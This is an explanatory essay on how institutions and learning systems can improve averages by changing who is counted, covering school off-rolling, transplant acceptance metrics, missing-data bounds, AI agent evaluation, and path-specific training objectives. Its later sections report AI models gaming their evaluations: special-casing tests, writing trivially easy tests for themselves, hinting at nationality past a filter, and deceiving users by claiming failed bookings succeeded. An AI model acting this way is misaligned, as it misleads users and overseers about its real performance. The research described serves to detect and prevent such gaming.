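Graduation rates rose after schools became accountable for them, and some of the rise seems to be real. In *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?*, Harris, Liu and colleagues found some strategic behaviour but also a substantial increase in what the population had learned, and concluded that accountability was a key contributor. Brookings' summary of the study, *Are America's rising high school graduation rates real*, notes that schools control the data behind the rates, which is a good reason to suspect the figures. The study supports holding schools accountable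 for graduation, but it doesn't compare the cohort rule with other ways of counting.

In England, the research group FFT Education Datalab proposed a different rule for pupils who change schools. School league tables counted only the pupils who finished at a school, so a school could improve its results by "off-rolling" a weak pupil, which means removing them from its register for its own benefit. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2018, part two* (2018) recommends weighting each pupil's result by the number of terms they spent at the school, out of the 15 terms in the five years before the main exams. If tᵢ is the number of terms and xᵢ the result, the school's score is

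(t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ)/(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Suppose a school has ten pupils and seven will pass. If everybody stays, the pass rate is 70%. If one of the other three leaves after 12 terms, before the exam year, the ordinary rate rises to 7/9, or 78%. The weighted rate is (7 × 15)/(9 × 15 + 12), or 71%, so most of the gain disappears. If the school removes the pupil after only three terms, the weighted rate is 76%. The proposal works best against removals just before the exams, but schools still have a reason to remove weak pupils early.

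The weighted rule also helps pupils who need a new school. If a school accepts a struggling pupil for the last year, the ordinary rule counts that pupil's result in full, while the weighted rule counts it a fifth as much as the result of a pupil who was there throughout.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to prove why a pupil left. This helps because, as the researchers say in UK Data Service's *Who's left?*, data alone can't show whether a departure was off-rolling. But it means a school is held partly responsible for a pupil whose family moved away for work. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left* (2017) says that a pupil who stayed only a year would count for little. The group thinks that most pupils who disappear without qualifications go into informal private or home schooling, and that officials could filter out the few who leave for other reasons.

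Researchers have tried the calculation on real pupils. Thomson's *Should schools be held accountable for all pupils they teach?* follows 518,000 pupils at about 2,800 schools from 2009 to 2014. In a later version of the analysis, 72.1% of better-off pupils and 45.2% of disadvantaged ones nationally reached grade 4, a standard pass, after reweighting, according to Tes' *Disadvantage gap widens when rolled pupils counted*. The gap was 1.3 percentage points wider than under the ordinary method because counting the leavers affected disadvantaged pupils more. These exercises used results that schools had already produced, so they can't show whether schools would off-roll fewer pupils under the new rule.

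### Judging hospitals on the organs they refuse

Following a cohort doesn't help if an institution turns people away before they join it. An American transplant programme, for example, can protect its survival figures by refusing organs that might lead to a poor result. Until 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, judged programmes only on how many patients and transplanted organs survived the first year.

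In July 2023 the network began to measure acceptance as well. OPTN's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* explains that the metric compares the number of organs a programme accepts with the number expected from similar offers across the country. The comparison allows for the quality of the organ, the patient's condition, the distance between donor and patient, and how many others had already refused it. The Alliance's *MPSC Metric* (2023), a guide for transplant centres, gives the formula:

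ratio = (offers accepted + 2)/(offers expected to be accepted + 2)

Adding two to both the accepted and expected counts keeps the ratio from swinging too much at small programmes. If a programme accepts six offers when the model predicts ten, its ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. Refusing a usable organ now counts against a programme, even though the patient who might have received it never enters the survival figures.

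However, programmes have some control over which offers count, because the metric excludes offers that they filter out automatically, such as organs from donors above a given age. Suppose the programme filters out 40 offers that it would have refused, of which the model predicts three would be accepted. The ratio rises to 8/9, or 0.89, although the programme accepts the same six organs. If other programmes would also have refused those 40 organs for similar patients, the expected number of acceptances would stay at ten and the ratio at 0.67. Filtering therefore raises the ratio most when it screens out organs that other programmes would use.

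A programme that filters offers only to raise its ratio is manipulating membership, but filters also have a legitimate purpose. Skipping a programme that would have refused an organ anyway gets the organ to a willing hospital sooner. The Alliance recommends more specific criteria because they spare staff from handling unwanted offers and reduce the number of refusals that count against the programme. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a heart programme that improved its screening and whose ratio rose from 0.74 to 1.74 in 2025. The programme received fewer offers but accepted more hearts, and filtering alone could not have increased the number it accepted. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single programme with no comparison group.

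Before the metric was introduced, centres were slow to adjust their filters. Yu, King and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System*, studied 192 kidney centres after a change in allocation rules. The median number of offers per centre rose from 223 to 349 a month between January 2021 and April 2022, but centres hardly changed their filters. The same group had earlier found that centres with stricter filters did not have higher acceptance ratios. Both findings come from a time when centres had less to gain from a high ratio, so they don't show how centres behave now.

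The best evidence on the new system comes from *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Two Year Monitoring Report* (Schnellinger, Gauntt and Noreen-Burns, 2024), which extends earlier trends to predict what would have happened without the reform. Hospitals used more of the available livers and lungs than predicted, and slightly more hearts, while the use of kidneys and pancreases followed the trend. Organ failure within a year of a transplant was no more common than predicted, and less common for kidneys. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the metrics were responsible, because other policies changed in the same years. The differences also tended to be smaller when the comparison started in July 2023, when the acceptance metric took effect.

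Critics of the reform feared that programmes would stop putting very sick patients on their waiting lists. A patient who isn't on the list can't receive an offer, so the programme can't refuse one. The network also planned, from July 2024, to judge programmes on deaths among waiting patients, which gives them a more direct reason to avoid listing the sickest. Schnellinger and colleagues found that programmes added more patients than predicted for kidneys, livers and hearts, and about as many as predicted for other organs. But the total can rise even as the sickest patients find it harder to get listed, and the report was too early to test the effect of the deaths metric. Detecting such exclusion would require a count of everyone with organ failure, listed or not, much as researchers used all heart-attack patients to check on heart surgeons.

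Another approach is to leave the cases programmes are most tempted to refuse out of their evaluations. In 2017 the network excluded some high-risk kidney transplants from its review criteria. Wey, Salkowski and colleagues (2019) report in *The Impact of Changes in OPTN Oversight of Kidney Programs* that the odds of using a kidney from the riskiest donors then rose by 27%. The odds for other kidneys also rose by 16%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exemption may explain little of the increase. The researchers found no clear change in how often programmes accepted the riskier offers.

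### Giving a range when results are missing

Counting missing members as failures removes the reward for losing them, but it can understate how well the group did. An evaluator can report a range instead. Suppose an agent has scores for 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and passed 60 of them. Its true pass rate is between 60%, if it would have failed all 20 missing tasks, and 80%, if it would have passed them all. The usual figure of 75% is accurate only if the agent would have passed the missing tasks at the same rate as the scored ones.

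In general, if c is the coverage and p is the pass rate among the scored members, the true rate lies between

cp and cp + (1 − c)

The range is as wide as the missing share, here 20 points. Economists call these worst-case limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They need no assumption about why results are missing, but they are often too wide to show which agent is better. An agent with a complete score of 70% might be better or worse than the one whose score is between 60% and 80%.

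Ranking agents by the lower end of the score range counts missing tasks as failures, so an agent can't gain by skipping them. An agent that skipped every task would come first if the ranking used the upper end, which counts missing tasks as passes.

An evaluator can narrow the range with good evidence about why results are missing. If five of the 20 missing tasks were lost to a power cut unrelated to the agent, the evaluator can reasonably assume that the agent would have passed them at the same 75% rate as the scored tasks. That adds 3.75 expected passes, so the overall pass rate ranges from 63.75% if the other 15 tasks all count as failures to 78.75% if they all count as passes. The same assumption would be wrong for tasks that ran out of time, because those are probably harder.

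In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds for experiments in which a treatment affects who has a result. Suppose a lottery gives job training to 100 of 200 applicants. Later, 90 of the trained applicants and 80 of the others have jobs. Among those with jobs, 60 of the trained workers (67%) and 52 of the untrained workers (65%) earn more than $20 an hour. This comparison may be unfair, because about ten of the trained workers would not have jobs without the training, and nobody knows which ten.

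Lee's method removes ten trained workers from the count in the two most extreme ways. If all ten are high earners, 50 of the remaining 80 earn more than $20, or 62.5%. If none are, 60 of the 80 do, or 75%. Ignoring chance, the effect of training on the share of high earners therefore lies between −2.5 and +10 percentage points among people who would have had a job with or without training. Worst-case bounds for all 200 applicants would run from −12 to +18 points.

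The narrower bounds are justified only if treatment was assigned at random and could only raise, or only lower, people's chances of being counted. Here, training must never have kept anyone out of a job, which would be false if some trained people turned down ordinary work to wait for something better. Lee's bounds also apply to a difference between two groups, so they can't narrow the range for a single agent's pass rate. In a comparison of two agents, the one-direction assumption fails if each crashes on tasks that the other completes.

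### A protocol for testing an AI agent

Each rule in the table deals with one of the five ways to raise an average without improving any member. An evaluator can combine these rules in a test of a coding agent, starting by fixing the list of tasks, the number of attempts and the meaning of each possible result before running anything.

| Way to raise the score | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Remove failing tasks or tests | Freeze the task list, and restore the original tests before scoring |
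| Add easy tasks | Freeze the task list |
| Reclassify failures as faulty tasks | Let reviewers judge tasks without seeing any agent's results |
| Leave refusals and timeouts uncounted | Count them as failures, and print coverage beside the score |
| Report the best of several runs or versions | Record every run and version in advance, and report them all |

Suppose the list has 100 tasks. Two reviewers who have seen the tasks and the reference solutions, but no results, reject four as impossible. The agent passes 60 of the other 96, fails 22, runs out of time on six and refuses five. The evaluator's own server crashes on the last three, even after a retry. An evaluator who counted only the runs that ended in a normal answer would report 60 of 82, or 73%. Under the protocol, the score lies between 60 and 63 of 96, or 62.5% and 65.6%, with 97% coverage. The report would also list the four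 rejected tasks and give the result on all 100, so that readers who disagree with the reviewers can recalculate the score.

Reviewers will miss some faulty tasks, and those tasks stay in once the list is frozen. If someone finds a fault later, the evaluator can correct it for every agent at once and publish the scores with and without the correction. The evaluator should check tasks that agents passed as well as those they failed, since checking only failures tends to raise scores. Checking all of them takes a lot of work, so on a long benchmark it may be more practical to review a random sample and estimate how many tasks are faulty.

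Restoring the tests before scoring has the same effect as making them read-only, and it is already common. SWE-bench Verified typically does this, according to CAISI. However, an agent then gets no credit for correcting an outdated test. Restoring the tests also doesn't stop special-casing, so CAISI suggests scoring with extra tests that use different values and that the agent hasn't seen.

Evaluators also have to agree on the test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had published. It now runs coding tests fully offline. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* reports that when Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. A frozen list becomes less useful as its answers spread, so evaluators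 eventually have to replace it and run some agents on both lists to keep the scores comparable.

The evaluator also has to review the transcripts, because an agent can break the rules in a run that looks like an ordinary pass. CAISI uses several language models to review them and has people check what the models flag. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. The evaluator should count every confirmed case as a failure, because discarding those runs can reward cheating.

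None of these rules controls how tasks get onto the list. A company that helps write a benchmark can favour the kind of work its own agent does well, and its score will still have full coverage and no exclusions. As a safeguard, the evaluator can first define a larger pool, such as every bug fixed in a set of projects during a given month, and draw the tasks from it at random. It can then publish how many drawn tasks it rejected and why.

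## Training objectives that give no credit for changing the group

A service that learns from its users can't keep the group fixed the way an evaluator can fix a list of tasks. Its developers can instead change the training objective, the score that training tries to improve, so that losing badly served users doesn't raise it.

Suppose a service has two groups of 100 users, and each user makes one request. The service gets 10% of the first group's requests wrong and 40% of the second group's, so its average error is 25%. Three different changes would lower that average to 20%:

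| Change | Users | Average error, current users | Average error, original users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 25% | 25% |
| Half of the second group leaves | 150 | 20% | 25% |
| 100 people like the first group join | 300 | 20% | 25% |
| The second group's error falls to 30% | 200 | 20% | 20% |

Training that counts only current users gives all three changes the same credit, while training that counts the original users gives credit only for the real improvement.

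### Tracing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decision can affect its score. It has a node for the decision, a node for the score and a node for each other relevant fact, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The diagram for this service contains two chains:

- action → errors on each user → average error
- action → who stays → average error

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to find what they call instrumental control incentives. A system has one over a variable if it could change its score through its influence on that variable, with all its other effects held fixed. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score.

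The incentive can exist only if there is such a chain, whatever the numbers are, but the chain doesn't guarantee it. In the example, the service would gain nothing by losing members of either group if both had the same error rate. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

An optimizer can raise its score by changing the group when its actions affect who or what is in the group and membership affects the score. Developers can remove either effect. Making a test suite read-only removes the first, because a coding agent's actions no longer affect which tests count. Developers can't stop a service's actions from affecting who stays, so they have to make the score independent of who stays.

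Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to users' opinions. A recommender that maximizes clicks might show polarizing posts because they make people's clicks easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This still rewards the recommender for finding posts the user would like, but not for changing what the user likes. It works only if the separate model leaves out the effects of earlier posts, for example because its developers trained it on posts that users saw individually.

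### Scoring an action as if nobody had left

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this approach into a general method. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate influence over it could easily do harm. A path-specific objective gives an action credit for its effects on the score, except those that pass through the delicate part. This credit is calculated as if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action.

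Membership can be the delicate part. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two groups' shares of the users, e₁ and e₂ for their error rates, a for the action and ā for the default action. The ordinary objective is to minimise

s₁(a)e₁(a) + s₂(a)e₂(a)

and the path-specific objective is to minimise

s₁(ā)e₁(a) + s₂(ā)e₂(a)

In the second formula, the action still affects the error rates, but the shares come from the default. If the action drives away half of the second group, the ordinary average is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%. The path-specific average is ½ × 10% + ½ × 40% = 25%, the same as before. It therefore credits the system only for what performative prediction calls learning, not for steering.

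Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the natural course of the delicate part. A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a trusted default policy. A state baseline uses a rule for how that part usually changes, such as a normal monthly loss of users. The crudest method assumes the part stays fixed. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive to influence that part will return.

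The researchers first tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing on the short way blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. When the researchers made 10% of this agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way.

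A service trained like this would not be trained to drive away its difficult users, but it would adapt to their absence. Suppose its developers reset the baseline to the current membership every month. If half of the second group left, that group's share of the average would fall from half to a third, and the next round of training would give less weight to its remaining members. Keeping the original shares in the baseline avoids this.

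The second test used the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built. Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests without noticeably lowering accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

Farquhar and colleagues treated only users' interests as delicate in this experiment, so it did not test protection against changes in membership. They deliberately left loyalty, which determines how often users visit, unprotected because they thought a service could legitimately build loyalty by being good. As they intended, the method did not noticeably affect the drift in loyalty. A direct test would repeat the experiment with loyalty treated as delicate.

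### Simpler objectives and how to game them

A full path-specific objective needs a model of what would have happened otherwise, but developers could use simpler rules. The table shows how four such rules would score the three changes to the example service.

| Objective | Half of the second group leaves | 100 easy users join | The second group's error falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on a fixed reference population | No change | No change | 5 points better |
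| Average error, with at least 90% of original users kept | Forbidden | 5 points better | 5 points better |
| Average error, plus 0.2 points per departure | 5 points worse | 5 points better | 5 points better |
| Total number of correct answers | 30 fewer | 90 more | 10 more |

Training on the average for a fixed reference population works best because departures and arrivals don't change who is counted. But if the system can recognise the reference members, it can serve them well and neglect everyone else. The reference population also goes out of date, and newcomers with different needs don't count until the developers update it.

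*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a neural network to choose which examples to decline while it learns to predict the rest. The user sets a target coverage, the share of examples the network should predict. According to a *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the method adds a quadratic penalty to the loss, with a weight λ that sets how much coverage matters.

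If the penalty is too small, a system can gain by breaking the rule. Suppose the target is 90% and the example service keeps only 75% of its users. The shortfall is 0.15, and its square is 0.0225. With λ at 1, the penalty is 2.25 percentage points, less than the five points the service gains by losing those users. With λ at 10, the penalty is 22.5 points, which is more than the gain.

Even a strict minimum of 90% would let the service lose 20 users. If all 20 came from the second group, the average error would fall to 42/180, or 23.3%. A separate 90% minimum for each group would limit the second group's losses to ten users, so the average could fall only to 24.2%.

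A penalty for each departure also has to be large enough to cancel the gain from losing users. Losing 50 users lowers the average by five points, so the service would still come out ahead if the penalty were below 0.1 points per person. But the service can avoid a large penalty by making accounts hard to close, and it would also be penalized for users who left because they no longer needed it.

Carroll and colleagues tested a similar penalty on changes in preferences. They defined some changes as safe, such as those that would occur under random recommendations, and penalised a simulated recommender for departing from them. With the penalty, preferences stayed significantly closer to the safe ones. But Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people can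 change their minds for good reasons. People can also have good reasons to leave a service.

A joint target rewards both the number of people served and the quality of the service. One example is the total number of correct answers, which equals the number of users multiplied by average accuracy. Like other totals, it discourages driving people away but rewards adding easy users. In the table, adding 100 easy users raises the total nine times as much as fixing the service for the second group.

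A service can still meet limits on both group size and average error by changing who is in the group. Suppose the service must have at least 200 users and an average error of at most 20%. It can replace 50 members of the second group with 50 people like those in the first, which leaves 200 users and an average error of 17.5%. A coverage rule that counts users without checking who they are has the same weakness.

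### Choosing whose feedback counts

All these objectives assume that the developers have already decided what counts as an error. But some systems learn their goals from people's feedback while they act. If such a system can influence whose feedback it gets, it may be able to choose an easier goal.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 points and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would score more if the parent said banker.

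| What the child believes about the parents' answers | What the choice of parent can change | Name for the process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| They are independent, and either answer is equally likely from each | The answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The goal itself | Riggable |

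A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the goal the agent should expect to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts the agent's behaviour doesn't affect, so asking only reveals those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow manipulation.

For example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if its own colour loses. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the agent gains from the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

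A riggable process can even make an agent accept a result that is worse under every possible goal. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor, even though asking her leaves the child one point worse off by the standard of either goal.

One proposed remedy scores the agent by the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the default was to ask the mother, and her answer counted as the correct goal. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask either. Without an answer, it gave each goal equal weight, so it went for the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the correct goal. The agent with the remedy went straight for the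 doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

A system that decides which customers to survey could raise its average rating by not asking the ones who would complain. Before the system starts to act, developers can prevent this by choosing the people whose ratings will count. The system may still influence what those people say. The choice of raters also affects everyone else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calculates, for 2,387 people who rated AI answers, how each person's participation affected the welfare of others.

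*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another uninfluenceable design, in which the system treats feedback as evidence about a goal it can't change. These designs make later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to make many decisions in advance.

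### Language models that write their own tests

A language model can also add easy members to the set that determines its score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests, and another language model rated whether they were valid and correct. The model being trained then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

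When a model writes tests and then writes programs that are scored on them, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the programs' rewards. A model trained this way learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set in which every test had the same right answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had not written.

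MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Farquhar and colleagues justify the method with the same kind of causal diagram used for path-specific objectives. In their experiment, writing easy tests could still raise the later pass rate, but the test-writing step got no credit for it. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning had the same rewards to learn from. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests.

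This experiment comes closer than the others to language-model training in which the system shapes its own group metric. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model now, and the researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much it would help a current coding agent.

MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as special-casing the tests. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on what happens later. In one experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and made decisions from the summaries. When approval was based on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer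 the method may come to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A drawback of MONA is that an overseer may not approve a good plan that looks strange. In 2025, the researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

In self-play training, a model generates its own tasks, so it has even more control over which tasks are in the set. One part of the system, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the proposer a higher reward for a task if training on it would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a fixed set of reference problems. In the coding experiments, the proposer's prompts did not contain those problems, so it could not simply copy them.

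*Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that better rewards may not be enough. It compared seven combinations of rewards and entry rules on each of two programming tasks. Training collapsed irreversibly without the gate that decided which generated tasks entered the training data, whatever the rewards. This result concerns training stability rather than the gaming of an average, but it is a reason to control entry as well as the objective.

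### What the objective cannot see

Developers who want to score an action on the original users have to know how well it would have served those who left. A speech-recognition company can run its new model on old recordings from former customers, if it still has them and is allowed to use them. Developers of a recommender can't do the same, because they don't know what former readers would have clicked on.

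Suppose 50 members of the second group leave and the service makes 30 errors on the 150 users who remain. Its error rate on all 200 could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. The developers could assume that the leavers resembled the rest of their group, but people often leave because a service works unusually badly for them. In another case, the service might get 50% of the leavers' requests wrong and 30% of those from the rest of the second group. The assumption would then put the average at 20%, when the true figure was still 25%. The objective would credit the service with a five-point improvement for losing its worst-served users, although it was designed to give no such credit.

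*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) models services that get data only from the people who choose them. Some people choose the most accurate service, while others stick with a service they prefer, regardless of its quality. A service can learn something about the people it serves badly from these loyal users, but loyal users may differ from the people who left.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so collecting more data doesn't always help. The objective combines the errors that follow from one action with the membership that would have followed from another, and no real group of users experiences both. Developers can calculate the effect in a simulation, but only if they have the right causal diagram and a realistic model of how people behave.

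Work on reward models, which score language models' answers, faces a similar difficulty. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to make a reward model ignore irrelevant features such as length. Ideally, developers would compare the same answer at different lengths, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. The method therefore enforces a weaker statistical condition, which any model that ignores length satisfies but which a model can also satisfy without ignoring length.

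Removing the incentive to lose users also doesn't stop a service from losing them by accident. Suppose an update cuts the first group's error from 10% to 4% but raises the second group's from 40% to 44%. The average over the original users falls from 25% to 24%, so a path-specific objective favours the update, and more of the second group may leave. Distributionally robust optimization would reject the update if the developers had set the method to protect groups of that size. Even random recommendations, which pursue no objective, changed users' interests in the simulated news service.

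Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only when the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. A service's membership is probably less stable, because people readily leave services that work badly for them.

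A system can also keep everyone in the group and manipulate their ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, a model learned to recognise those users and give them such advice, while treating the others normally. In another test, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Talking the user out of the trip resembles changing who is in the group, because a user who withdraws a request is no longer waiting for a booking.

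### When the group should change

Path-specific objectives need a definition of what would have happened naturally. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences and found faults in all of them. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can hold that person to views they would have outgrown. Using the preferences they would have developed without the system avoids this, but gives the system no reason to help them develop better ones. Forbidding any influence on preferences made doing nothing the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

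A service that does nothing has no users, so it is hard to use as a baseline for membership. Developers could use last year's version instead, but it may also have been driving people away. If it would have lost 20 members of the second group, the baseline would exclude those 20, and the example service would start from an average error of 23.3% instead of 25%.

A good service should also attract people. Suppose that reducing the second group's error to 30% brings in 100 more people like them. The average error is then 23.3% over all 300 users, compared with 20% over the original 200. The ordinary objective therefore penalises the service for attracting people who are hard to serve, while the path-specific objective leaves them out, so neither gives the service credit for helping 100 more people.

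Ignoring arrivals could be a serious mistake on a platform where each side depends on the other, such as a service with viewers and content providers. An objective that held membership fixed would give a recommender no credit for attracting a provider whom many viewers wanted. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) studies services of this kind and compares policies by total welfare and by the size of both populations.

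Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence on a person only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences that person might come to have. A similar rule for membership would give credit for a change only if nobody who joined, left or stayed was worse off. The service could then gain by attracting people it helps, or by referring a user to a better provider, but not by driving people away. This might rule out almost every change in a large group, since somebody usually loses a little. It would also require the service to find out what happened to the people who left.
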